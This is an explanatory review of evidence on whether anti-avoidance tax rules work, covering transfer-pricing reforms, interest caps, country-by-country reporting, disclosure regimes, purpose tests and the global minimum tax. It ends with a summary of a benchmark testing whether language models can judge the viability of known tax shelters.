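The reform did greatly increase demand for advice. According to the heads of the transfer-pricing departments at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), their number of transfer-pricing experts in Chile rose from 8 to 95 within three years. Online employment profiles show a smaller rise, from 9 to 67. The number of other tax consultants did not grow in the same way. The Big Four could expand quickly because the rules followed an international standard that experts from Argentina, Colombia and Venezuela already knew how to work with.

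Bustos and colleagues' interviews showed that companies usually came to these experts for help with the new reports, and the experts then sold them tax planning as well. One former consultant recalled telling clients every year, "You are losing a lot of money in this transaction", until they changed their prices. In the fixed-cost model, the reform forced companies to pay part of the cost of starting to shift profit, even if they didn't intend to shift any, because organizing internal transactions for the reports is also the first step in planning them.

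Consultants often advised companies to concentrate services such as marketing in a few well-chosen countries. In tax records, the number of countries where multinationals paid affiliates fell by 36% after the reform. The whole decline was in non-haven countries, and it was largest for services. This fits the interviews but does not prove that tax planning increased, because companies also have ordinary business reasons to centralize.

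Bustos and colleagues use a model to show how a reform of this kind could backfire. Tougher enforcement makes profit shifting less rewarding, but the paperwork leads companies to hire consultants, who are better at shifting profit than the companies' own accountants. Suppose that 20 companies in 100 have consultants and move $10 million each, while the rest move nothing. A reform doubles the expected cost of misreporting, so each company with a consultant moves $5 million instead. But the paperwork leads 30 more companies to hire consultants, so 50 companies move $5 million each, and the total rises from $200 million to $250 million.

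The evidence that the reform failed is stronger than the evidence about why. Because Chilean tax filings don't record advisers, nobody could test whether the companies that hired consultants shifted more profit. Some interviewees sold tax planning and so had reason to describe it as effective. A simpler explanation for the failure is that 54 audits a year among about 5,500 multinationals deterred few of them, although the tax authority also made many checks without contacting companies.

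The evidence also comes from one reform in one country, and the data end in 2015. Chile's corporate tax rate was 17% before the reform, so companies there had less to gain from shifting profit than companies in most rich countries. The rate rose to 20% in 2011, which could have encouraged more shifting just as the new rules discouraged it, but the results held when Bustos and colleagues accounted for the change.

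Wier (2018), in *Tax-motivated transfer mispricing in South Africa*, reached a similar result with a different method. Customs records of individual transactions showed that multinationals' prices departed from arm's-length prices, and an OECD-recommended reform had no long-term effect on this mispricing. The estimated tax loss was only 0.5% of corporate tax payments, so even eliminating the mispricing would have raised little money.

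Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato (2025), in *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?*, looked for similar booms in other countries. Relative to related professions, the number of transfer-pricing consultants more than doubled in Chile and grew by roughly 60 to 70% in Spain and Uruguay. It did not change significantly in Colombia, which had tightened its rules least and already had many consultants. The study did not examine tax payments, so the reforms in Spain and Uruguay may have worked despite the extra consultants.

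### Documentation rules in Europe

European evidence on similar rules is much more favorable. Lohse and Riedel (2013, *Do Transfer Pricing Laws Limit International Income Shifting?*) studied about 32,500 subsidiaries and parent companies of multinationals in 26 European countries from 1999 to 2009, a period when many of these countries began requiring companies to document how they set their transfer prices. If companies shift profit, those in countries with higher tax rates should report less of it. Lohse and Riedel tested whether this relationship weakened after countries introduced documentation rules.

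They estimate that the rules reduced profit shifting by about half on average. The next table gives the reductions relative to countries with no effective rules. Each range covers two measures of profitability.

| | Operating profit | Profit including interest |
|---|---|---|
| Tax officials ask for documentation during audits | 35–61% | 19–38% |
| The law requires documentation | 53–85% | 39–63% |

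Companies can also shift profit through loans, and the interest does not affect operating profit. The second column shows the rules' effect on profit after interest. If companies had simply replaced inflated invoices with loans, this effect would have been small. It is smaller than the effect on operating profit but still substantial, which suggests that companies did not fully replace the profit shifting they lost.

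In one specification, special penalties for breaking transfer-pricing rules were associated with a further reduction of about 14%. This fits Bustos and colleagues' model, in which enforcement reduces profit shifting more reliably than paperwork does.

The European estimates may overstate how well the rules worked. Governments chose when to adopt them and may have tightened other parts of tax enforcement at the same time. Lohse and Riedel allowed for a general decline in profit shifting and for some other anti-avoidance rules, but they could not measure everything a tax authority does. They also left out companies without an operating profit, which may include some of the most aggressive avoiders.

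The Chilean study isolates the effect of its reform better, while the European one covers many more reforms. Both could be right if large advisory industries already existed in much of Europe, because documentation rules there would then have introduced fewer companies to tax planning. Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato's results for Colombia are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

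### Caps on interest deductions

Companies can deduct interest from taxable profit, so a multinational can save tax by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country lend to one in a high-tax country. Many countries now limit the deduction to 30% of a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, roughly its operating profit before writing off equipment. Small amounts of interest are usually exempt from the limit.

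Suppose a subsidiary taxed at 25% has such earnings of $100 million and borrows $1 billion at 5% from a sister company taxed at 10%. It deducts $50 million of interest, which saves the group $7.5 million. Under the cap it can deduct only $30 million, but the lender still owes tax on all $50 million, so the saving falls to $2.5 million. If the group cuts the loan to $600 million, interest falls to the $30 million limit and the saving rises to $4.5 million.

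Jamal (2026), in *Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation*, studied more than 170,000 subsidiaries in 40 countries from 2010 to 2021. After countries introduced caps on interest deductions, subsidiaries whose interest costs had been above the cap clustered just below it. They also reported higher profits and paid higher effective tax rates than comparable companies. Companies with unusually high interest costs might have cut them anyway, but that would not explain why they clustered just below the cap.

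*More Is Not Always Better* (Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, 2026), a review of the European Union's rules against avoidance, reports that earlier research agrees that such limits reduce lending within multinationals. The limits achieve this aim, but they also make investment more expensive for companies that rely on debt. Jamal found that investment fell by about 11% at the subsidiaries above the cap. The review also describes a 2025 study by De Simone and co-authors, which estimates that the EU's caps reduced affected companies' investment by 18%.

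Part of this cost comes from the rule's design. The EU's caps cover loans from independent banks as well as from affiliates, so they penalize borrowing unrelated to profit shifting. They are also tightest when a company's earnings are low, which is often when it most needs to borrow.

The United Kingdom tried a different design in 2010. *Real Responses to Anti-Tax Avoidance* (Bilicka, Qi and Xing, 2021) describes its "worldwide debt cap", which compared a multinational's UK debt with the debt of the whole group and denied tax relief on the excess. The cap was aimed more directly at groups that concentrate debt in one country, but it still had side effects. Jamal cites the study as evidence that rules against avoidance raise companies' cost of capital.

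Documentation rules may also deter investment. Merlo, Riedel and Wamser found that German multinationals were less likely to locate subsidiaries in countries that had introduced or tightened documentation requirements or limits on debt. A legislature that wants investment as well as revenue can therefore close a gap and still end up further from its true objective.

### Companies that switch routes

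Interest caps offer a test for substitution because they should not directly affect a company's earnings before interest. Saunders-Scott (2015), in *Substitution Across Methods of Profit Shifting*, found that those earnings were 3.8% lower at multinationals after countries introduced earnings-based caps. Companies probably moved more profit through transfer prices because they could no longer deduct as much interest.

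That would cancel only part of the patch's effect. Suppose a company earns $100 million before interest and deducts $40 million of interest. Capping the deduction at 30% of earnings raises its taxable profit from $60 million to $70 million. If its earnings then fall by 3.8%, to $96.2 million, the most it can deduct falls to about $28.9 million and its taxable profit is about $67.3 million. The treasury loses roughly a quarter of the taxable profit that the cap added. The share could be larger at companies that the cap constrains, because 3.8% is an average for multinationals in general.

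But the fall in earnings may have another cause. If the caps reduced investment, as Jamal found, companies would eventually earn less even if they never changed a transfer price.

*On the Interdependency of Profit Shifting Channels* (Nicolay, Nusser and Pfeiffer, 2017) provides better evidence of substitution, using European data and a French reform that restricted debt shifting. Companies that had been shifting profit through debt relied more on transfer prices after limits on debt became stricter. The response was stronger at companies with many patents and other intangible assets, even where transfer-pricing rules were also strict. This is what one would expect if companies were switching routes, since intangible assets are the hardest to price. A general fall in investment would not obviously produce this pattern.

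Some taxpayers may switch to breaking the law. *An experimental analysis of tax avoidance policies*, by Malik, Mihm and Timme, found in a laboratory experiment that a policy that reduced avoidance could also increase evasion. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because people in a laboratory risk much less than a company that hides income from a tax authority.

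Switching to other methods of avoidance does not seem to have canceled the combined effect of Europe's rules. Koch and colleagues describe a 2025 study based on large European companies' published explanations of why their tax rates differ from the statutory rate. Profit shifting lowered the companies' effective rates by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points from 2011 to 2017, but by only 0.5 to 0.6 points after 2018. The EU introduced several rules in those years, so the decline cannot be attributed to any one rule, and companies may have found methods that their explanations do not reveal.

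### When a patch holds

Patches seem to hold better when they depend on a number that companies cannot easily change without giving up the avoidance. A tax official can calculate an interest cap from a company's accounts, whereas an arm's-length price is often debatable and a good consultant can usually defend a favorable one. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bustos and colleagues cite a study of another simple rule in Ecuador, where a tax on financial transactions significantly reduced dividend payments to tax havens.

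A numerical limit is not enough to close a gap if companies can manipulate the number. Older limits on interest deductions capped the ratio of a company's debt to its equity, the money its owners put in. Jamal notes that multinationals got around these limits by moving equity between subsidiaries or relabeling debt as something else. A limit based on a subsidiary's reported earnings is harder to manipulate, because any earnings added to get a larger deduction are taxable.

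The effect of closing a gap also depends on how many countries close it. When only some countries had interest caps, investment rose by about 9% at other subsidiaries in the same groups, almost entirely abroad and especially in high-tax countries without caps. When the caps covered every country where a group operated, this movement abroad stopped, and investment instead rose by about 11% at the group's unconstrained subsidiaries in the same country as the constrained one. A rule that pushes investment abroad when one country adopts it can therefore work when many do. Minimum taxes go further by covering many avoidance routes at once.

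The balance between enforcement and paperwork probably matters too, though the evidence comes mainly from Bustos and colleagues' model and interviews. Some consultants they interviewed thought more audits would recover a lot of money, but another said, "The more audits, the better it is for the Big Four." Tax authorities also struggle to keep their experts. One interviewee said the person who wrote Chile's transfer-pricing regulation later took a highly paid job at a Big Four firm.

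If skilled companies find new ways to avoid tax more easily, closing a gap should work less well against them. Bustos and colleagues point out that reporting requirements have raised tax collection from small firms with simple accounts, unlike the multinationals in Chile. But the Chilean reform had no detectable effect on the tax paid by smaller multinationals either, which may have had less expertise of their own but could hire the same consultants.

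## Disclosure, purpose tests and minimum taxes

Governments can patch a specific gap only after they learn about it. Three broader designs do not have this limit. Disclosure rules make companies reveal their arrangements, purpose tests let courts reject arrangements made mainly to save tax, and minimum taxes limit how far a company can lower its tax rate, whatever method it uses.

### Country-by-country reporting

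Tax officials used to see mainly the local part of a multinational. A French auditor might know that a French subsidiary paid a sister company in Bermuda €40 million for the use of a brand, but not that the sister company had only three employees. Under *country-by-country reporting*, which European Union (EU) countries have required since 2016, multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million tell tax authorities their profit, tax and number of staff in each country. By 2026, 120 jurisdictions had such laws, according to the advisory firm Andersen's summary of OECD data, *2026 OECD Corporate Tax Update* (2026). Tax authorities keep these reports confidential and use them mainly to decide which companies to audit.

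The threshold makes the rule's effect unusually easy to study. A group with €760 million of revenue probably resembles one with €740 million in most respects, but only the larger one has to report. In *Does Private Country‐by‐Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Joshi (2020) compared groups just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity, and also compared how the two sets of groups changed over time. Reporting raised effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points, or €1 million to €2 million a year for a group with €100 million of profit. Signs of reduced profit shifting appeared only in 2018, and Joshi considers that effect limited.

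*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) found a similar rise of about one point. The rise was larger at companies whose chance of detection had increased more, as one would expect if fear of audits caused it.

But Hugger also found that affected companies did not pay more tax in total, possibly because they reduced their economic activity. For example, if a company's tax rate rises from 20% to 21% while its profit falls from €100 million to €95 million, it still pays about €20 million.

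The effect was also too small to reverse the general decline in effective tax rates. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, found that multinationals' rate in the EU fell by 2.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2022. It might have fallen further without the reports.

### Companies just below the threshold

A company can avoid reporting by keeping its revenue under €750 million. Hugger (2024) found that companies began to cluster just below the threshold after the rule took effect, much as Spanish companies did below the threshold for stricter monitoring. The response was stronger among private companies and among those that avoided tax more aggressively.

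This clustering could also exaggerate the measured benefit of reporting. If companies with low tax rates move from just above the threshold to just below it, the average tax rate rises among companies above the threshold and falls among those below, even if no company pays more tax. Only companies already near €750 million can easily make this move, so it probably explains at most a small part of the effect.

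Other companies changed where they did business. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, found that affected multinationals added staff and physical assets mainly in European countries with preferential tax regimes, with no such increase in the larger European economies. A subsidiary with €40 million of profit looks less suspicious with 60 employees than with three, so a company can improve its report by moving staff to the subsidiary without moving any profit out.

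Whether this counts as a failure depends on what legislators wanted. If they wanted profit and activity in the same place, the companies complied, but if they wanted to protect revenue and jobs in high-tax countries, the rule may have made things worse.

The rule seems to have affected the most aggressive companies less. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) also used the €750 million cutoff and found that reporting raised effective tax rates. In a later version of the study, most of the increase came from moderately aggressive companies, which had low tax rates without subsidiaries in havens. Aggressive companies with known haven subsidiaries responded only modestly. They may have had better advisers or already paid for structures too valuable to give up.

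### Reports that anyone can read

After the financial crisis, the EU began requiring banks to publish some country-by-country figures. Overesch and Wolff (2021), in *Financial Transparency to the Rescue*, found that multinational banks' tax expense rose relative to that of banks the rule did not cover. The increase was larger at banks with significant activities in tax havens, in contrast to the results for confidential reports.

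Publicity may affect heavy users of havens more because it exposes them to journalists and customers as well as auditors. However, Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane (2025) cite a study that found the largest European banks did not use havens less after the rule took effect. A bank could keep its haven subsidiary but report less profit there.

By the end of 2026, an EU directive will also require about 6,000 multinationals in other industries to publish their figures. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) reports that after the EU announced the directive in 2021, effective tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points among listed European companies under scrutiny. Rates fell by more than 7 points among banks, which the directive exempts.

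These changes are surprisingly large for a rule that had not yet forced anyone to publish anything. The global minimum tax that countries agreed on in 2021 could also have led companies to change their plans, although an earlier version of the study, by Soffe, tries to separate the two effects. The fall in banks' rates is another reason for caution. If those rates fell for reasons specific to banks, such as unusual profits or losses, any comparison with banks would make the directive look more effective than it was.

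### The schedule of uncertain tax positions

American disclosure rules require companies to report doubtful claims directly. Since 2007, a US company that takes a tax benefit it might lose in a dispute has had to record a *reserve* in its accounts for the tax it may have to pay later. Towery explains in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty* that the IRS couldn't tell from the published total whether the doubtful claims were on US or foreign tax returns. In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which large companies list their uncertain federal tax positions.

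A company has to list a position only if it has recorded a reserve for it or expects to go to court over it. Suppose a company claims a $10 million tax saving on its return and thinks it might lose $4 million of it in a settlement. If it records the $4 million as a reserve, it must describe the position to the IRS. If its advisers persuade the auditor that the whole saving is safe, it can claim the same $10 million without a reserve and usually leave the position off the form.

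*Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting* (Towery 2017) used confidential tax returns to test for this response. After Schedule UTP took effect, companies reported lower reserves but did not claim fewer of the uncertain benefits. *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?* found a similar pattern for 2008 to 2013. Companies reported significantly smaller uncertain benefits, but their cash tax rates did not change.

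These findings are a warning for other studies of disclosure. A researcher who saw only the published reserves would have concluded that the schedule had reduced aggressive tax planning. The reserves were both a measure of avoidance and a trigger for scrutiny, so companies had a reason to report smaller ones.

The schedule may still have helped the IRS. Manlove (2025) reviews evidence that it gave the agency better information than the public accounts did and was an effective audit tool. Companies might then lose more of their doubtful claims in audits, even if they kept making as many.

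### Disclosing schemes in the United Kingdom

The shelter boom of the 1990s led the United States to require disclosure of certain kinds of transaction, and the United Kingdom followed in 2004 with the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules. These put the main duty on the promoter, who must tell HMRC about any scheme with certain "hallmarks", such as a fee that depends on the tax saved or an effort to keep the scheme secret. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which its users put on their tax returns. Officials can then see who is using the scheme and ask Parliament to close the gap before many more people join.

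In 2012 the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years. It found that the disclosure rules had helped HMRC change tax law and stop some kinds of avoidance, but found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes. Disclosure had helped officials discover schemes faster than they could deal with them, and HMRC had about 41,000 unresolved cases involving marketed schemes.

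Promoters could sell a scheme quickly before Parliament closed it, or argue that it had none of the hallmarks. In 2014 Parliament reduced the benefit of delay by letting HMRC demand the disputed tax upfront from users of disclosed schemes. This made disclosed schemes less attractive but gave promoters another reason not to disclose.

A fall in disclosures is hard to interpret because promoters may be designing fewer schemes or hiding more of them. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo, 2026) reports a decline in the mandatory reporting of avoidance schemes across the countries tracked by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. The OECD counts only 33 jurisdictions with scheme-disclosure rules that meet its recommendations, according to Andersen's summary.

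### Rules and standards

Disclosure helps officials find gaps, but someone still has to close them or challenge the companies that use them. A purpose test lets a court reject an arrangement that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

Lawyers distinguish *rules*, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule permits before people act, while a court decides what a standard permits afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to write but less to apply.

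In Kaplow's analysis, whether a detailed rule or a standard is better depends largely on how often a situation arises. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $1,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $20,000 to apply, because taxpayers need legal advice and some go to court. The rule is cheaper if more than about 237 cases arise. For a situation that comes up ten times, the standard costs $700,000 and the rule about $5 million.

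In *Formalism in the Tax Law*, David Weisbach (1999) pointed out that tax planning undermines the case for writing simple rules for common transactions and paying little attention to rare ones, because taxpayers can choose which transactions to carry out. A rule might handle 9,990 of 10,000 transactions correctly and lose $100,000 on each of the other ten, for a total of $1 million. Once advisers notice the error, they can redesign 2,000 ordinary transactions to look like the rare ones, and the loss grows to about $200 million.

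Weisbach concluded that an anti-abuse standard can make tax law simpler. Lawmakers can keep a simple rule and let courts reject transactions that exploit its errors, instead of writing a complicated rule for every strange transaction an adviser might construct.

His argument also implies that a purpose test should matter most where taxpayers are good at finding errors. A legislature facing only unskilled taxpayers could tolerate a flawed rule, since few would find the flaw.

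### Purpose tests in court

American judges developed a purpose test long before Congress enacted one. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court refused to recognize a corporate reorganization that followed the words of the statute but had no business purpose. Later courts developed this reasoning into the *economic substance doctrine*, which Congress put into the tax code in 2010. To satisfy it, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its federal tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal tax.

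The United Kingdom adopted a *general anti-abuse rule* in 2013. It applies only if an arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This double test protects taxpayers when informed people could reasonably disagree about an arrangement. It makes the law more predictable but leaves much debatable avoidance alone.

Critics object that vague standards make the law uncertain and give judges too much power. A dispute over Compaq, a computer maker, shows how much the outcome can depend on the court. In 1992 Compaq bought shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum just before a dividend and sold them about an hour later, keeping the right to the dividend. The Netherlands withheld tax on the dividend, and Compaq claimed a credit for it on its US tax return.

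| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dividend before Dutch tax | $22.55 million |
| Loss on the shares, including trading costs | $20.65 million |
| Profit before Dutch tax | $1.90 million |
| Dutch tax withheld | $3.38 million |
| Loss after Dutch tax | $1.48 million |

The US Tax Court treated the Dutch tax as a cost. By that measure, Compaq's trade was certain to lose money without the tax credit, so the court denied the credit. In 2001 an appeals court measured profit before Dutch tax, found that the trade made money, and reversed the decision. Although the standard was broad, it needed a specific fix, so in the 2010 law Congress told the Treasury to write regulations that would count foreign taxes as a cost in appropriate cases.

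Skilled advisers can also design an arrangement to pass the test. They might add a real investment with a small chance of profit, or record business reasons for a decision the company made for tax reasons. The 2010 law addresses the first tactic by counting a possible profit only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. The second is harder to stop, because a court has to infer a company's purpose from documents the company wrote.

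The law also doubles the penalty, from 20% to 40% of the unpaid tax, if a company does not disclose a transaction that fails the test. In the earlier example, a shelter cost $1 million and saved $10 million, and the IRS found one such shelter in three. If the shelter would certainly fail in court, a company that hides it still gains about $4.3 million on average under the higher penalty. A company that discloses it loses $3 million, assuming the IRS challenges every disclosed shelter. The penalty therefore gives companies little reason to disclose unless the chance of detection is much higher.

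### Do purpose tests reduce avoidance?

The best evidence that purpose tests deter avoidance is indirect. Graham and colleagues' survey found that many companies with access to expert advice turned down tax strategies that lacked a business purpose, so the test seems to have influenced at least some sophisticated taxpayers. But executives may prefer to cite a legal reason, and the survey cannot show how many of the strategies they would have accepted without the test.

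The causal effect of a purpose test is hard to estimate because the test usually applies to every company from the same day, with no revenue threshold that would allow a comparison like Joshi's. The American law of 2010 also changed less than a wholly new test would have, because courts had already applied versions of it for 75 years. The EU required its members to adopt a general anti-avoidance rule by 2019, but introduced it alongside other anti-avoidance rules, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

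Purpose tests are also of little use against much ordinary profit shifting. A company that moves its patents to Ireland along with some of the engineers who manage them has a business there, whatever its reasons for moving. The dispute is then about the size of the payments for the patents, so a court must again determine the arm's length price.

### A floor under the tax rate

A minimum tax does not require anyone to judge a company's purpose or prices. Suppose a company moves $10 million of profit from a country with a 25% tax rate to one with no tax. The table shows what it gains with and without a 15% minimum.

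| | No minimum tax | 15% minimum | 15% minimum, with staff and equipment in the haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax saved at home | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Top-up tax | $0 | $1.5 million | $1.05 million |
| Net saving | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.45 million |

The minimum tax removes 60% of the gain from moving a given amount of profit, whether the company uses invoices, loans or a method unknown to tax officials. In the fixed-cost model of profit shifting, the tax-rate gap falls from 25 to 10 points. With a cost parameter *c* of 0.3, a company that already has a haven subsidiary would cut the share of profit it moves from 83% to 33%.

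The last column reflects a *carve-out*, an amount of profit that the global minimum tax exempts because a company has real activity in a country. The exemption started at about 10% of payroll and 8% of the value of tangible assets, and it will fall to 5% of each by 2033. In the example, the haven subsidiary has a payroll of $20 million and equipment worth $40 million, so 5% of each adds up to $3 million. The minimum tax then applies to only $7 million of the profit. In general:

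top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate in the country) × (profit there − exempt amount)

Under this formula, a company can lower its top-up tax by moving people and equipment to a low-tax country. De Simone and Olbert found companies doing this after country-by-country reporting began. The designers included the carve-out on purpose, so a company that builds a factory to benefit from it is not obviously exploiting a gap.

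### The global minimum tax in late 2026

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax, officially called Pillar Two, and the first of them began to apply it in 2024. It covers multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, the same threshold as country-by-country reporting. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* cites an estimate by Clifford and colleagues that groups of that size account for about 95% of the profits that multinationals shift to tax havens. Thomas reported for Reuters that more than 60 countries and territories had implemented the rules by July 2026.

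Under the agreement, the country where a company reports the profit has the first chance to collect the top-up tax. If it does not raise the tax to 15%, the parent company's country can collect the difference, and if that country does not do so, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that refuses to collect the tax therefore leaves the revenue to another government.

This is why some havens now expect more revenue. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) describes expected windfalls in Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were moving out because of the increase. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

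A tax windfall in a haven is ambiguous evidence about profit shifting. It shows that companies are paying tax on profit they used to report there almost tax-free, but also that they still report it there. The haven's revenue would fall if companies moved the profit back to where they earned it.

In January 2026, 147 countries accepted a *side-by-side* agreement that exempts groups with US parents from the top-up taxes other countries would charge on profits earned outside their borders. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that American groups still have to comply for 2024 and 2025, and that a country can still charge its own top-up tax on profit reported within its borders. Countries also have to write the exemption into national law. ACT (2026), a business lobby, complained in June 2026 that Japan was the only G7 country to have done so.

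The United States has its own 14% minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but the Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that it applies to a worldwide average. A company can therefore use high taxes in one country to shelter profit in another. Suppose an American group earns $50 million in a country that taxes it at 28% and $50 million in a haven with no tax. Its average foreign rate is 14%, so it owes no additional US tax. A 15% minimum applied in each country would cost it up to $7.5 million on the haven profit.

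### Forecasts and first results

Most figures about the global minimum tax come from models of what companies will do. These estimates have fallen as countries added exemptions and the OECD improved its data.

| OECD estimate | Additional revenue, as a share of global corporate tax |
|---|---|
| Forecast in 2023 | 9% |
| Forecast in 2024 | 6.5–8.1% |
| Forecast in July 2026, including the US arrangement | 3.2–5.4% |
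| Estimate for 2024, from companies' published accounts | 2.4–3.4% |

The first two forecasts appear in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (2026) by Adam Michel, a critic of the tax at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The July 2026 forecast comes from the OECD (2026), which also predicts that the tax will reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6% compared with a world without it, and shrink differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25%.

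In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory estimated that a 15% minimum tax could have raised about $270 billion that year, but that loopholes in the agreement would cut this to about $136 billion (Fortune, 2023). In *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting*, Boukal, Janský and Palanský used records of all multinationals active in Slovakia to predict that the minimum tax would raise the country's corporate tax revenue by 4%, with half of the increase coming from top-up taxes.

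Bachas and colleagues simulated a simple 15% minimum tax in 13 developing countries and found it could raise corporate tax revenue by 27% in the median country. This is a best case because it assumes the tax covers all of the largest 1% of companies, many of which probably do not belong to groups with at least €750 million of revenue. In Guatemala, for example, a company at the 90th percentile has revenue of only about $4.5 million.

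The OECD's *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (July 2026) is the first large study of the tax's actual results. It compares multinational groups just above and below the €750 million threshold before and after the tax began in 2024. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) puts the resulting rise in effective tax rates at 1 to 2 percentage points. The OECD study found no significant fall in investment or employment in the first year.

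The OECD used the change in tax rates to estimate that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, rather than counting the money treasuries received. It applied an effect measured among groups near the threshold to much larger groups, whose response could be quite different.

The rise in tax rates also does not show that companies shifted less profit. In the earlier example, a company that leaves its $10 million in the haven and pays the $1.5 million top-up has a higher effective rate but still reports its profit in the same place. The 22.6 to 44.6% reduction in profit shifting is still a forecast.

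Adam Michel argues that the results undermine the case for the tax, since the revenue is about a third of the amount projected in 2023. The comparison is a little unfair, because the projection was for widespread adoption and 2024 was a partial first year. Michel's argument that one year is too short to rule out harm to investment is more convincing. But he calculates an 8% fall in investment by applying other studies' estimates to the rise in tax rates, so that figure is also a forecast.

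### Ways around the floor

Companies and governments have begun to adapt to the minimum tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies restructuring and in some cases "sidestepping the spirit" of the rules. The OECD has already added a rule against arrangements that create artificial mismatches to qualify for a temporary exemption.

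Governments that want to attract companies can return some of the tax in another form. Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million and pays $15 million in tax, exactly 15%. If its host country cuts the tax bill by $5 million, the effective rate falls to 10% and a top-up tax takes back the whole $5 million. If the country pays the company a $5 million refundable credit that meets certain conditions, the rules treat the payment as income. The effective rate is then $15 million divided by $105 million, or 14.3%, and the top-up is $750,000, so the company keeps $4.25 million of the credit.

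The January 2026 agreement gave countries more room to offer such incentives when they reward real activity, and a senior OECD official linked this change to lower revenue forecasts, according to EY (2026). A minimum tax covers every method of shifting profit, but it still depends on definitions of tax and income. Countries that compete for investment have a reason to look for gaps in these definitions, which their governments helped write.

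### Which design has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for confidential country-by-country reporting. Several independent studies used the same threshold and found that effective tax rates rose, and the two numerical estimates are both roughly one or two percentage points. The evidence that the reporting raised revenue is much weaker. The reporting also had less effect on aggressive companies with haven subsidiaries, which are probably among the most sophisticated. Results for banks suggest that making the reports public may work better on such companies, but these results come from one unusual industry.

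The global minimum tax comes second. Its measured effect is about as large, but the evidence covers one year and mostly groups near the threshold, few of which are among the world's most skilled tax planners. Andersen reports that multinationals with low tax rates before the reform did see increases, which is encouraging because some of them presumably had low rates because they were good at avoiding tax. Adam Michel notes that the measured effect was smaller for American multinationals, though they already faced a US minimum tax. If the tax works on the most sophisticated companies, it is probably because it lowers the reward for every avoidance method at once, so they gain less from finding a new one.

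Britain's rules on disclosing tax avoidance schemes rank third. They gave officials useful information and helped Parliament close gaps, but the official figures do not show that they reduced avoidance overall. The rules also mostly cover marketed schemes, which the largest multinationals have less need to buy.

The causal evidence is weakest for purpose tests, although Weisbach makes a good argument for using them against skilled taxpayers. The survey suggests that these tests deter large companies from some packaged strategies, but Compaq's victory shows that a well-advised company can win in court.

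The American schedule of uncertain tax positions belongs at the bottom for a different reason. Fairly strong evidence shows that companies changed what they reported but kept claiming the tax benefits.

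## AI systems that search for tax and regulatory loopholes

Governments designed disclosure rules, purpose tests and minimum taxes with human tax planners in mind. AI systems can now look for gaps in the same laws, and a few research groups have tested how well they do it. Some also compared models of different ability on the same rules, which provides evidence on whether stronger systems exploit gaps more.

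### Thirty-six known tax strategies

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) presents Shelter Check, a test built from 36 American tax strategies already public. Most come from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, and two exploit flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act. Public accounts leave out the details a taxpayer would need, so reconstructing each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours.

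For each strategy, Shelter Check contains the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's starting position, the goal, the steps and an explanation of why they arguably work. It also contains a substitute step that makes the strategy fail. The researchers tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Llama 3.3, an older model without this ability.

They asked whether each strategy was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable strategy has enough support in the law that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties. A correct one would also be upheld in court. Many tax strategies are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope not to be audited.

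The next table shows how often the models called a strategy viable without seeing the expert's explanation. The last column applies these rates to an invented batch of 100 strategies, of which 30 work.

| Model | Real strategies called viable | Sabotaged strategies called viable | Share that work among those the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 51% |
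| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 33% |

Llama accepted almost everything, so its approval is very weak evidence that a strategy is sound. The three reasoning models were better at rejecting bad strategies, but the comparison favors them somewhat because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had rewritten the sabotaged steps until those models, but not Llama, stopped calling the results correct.

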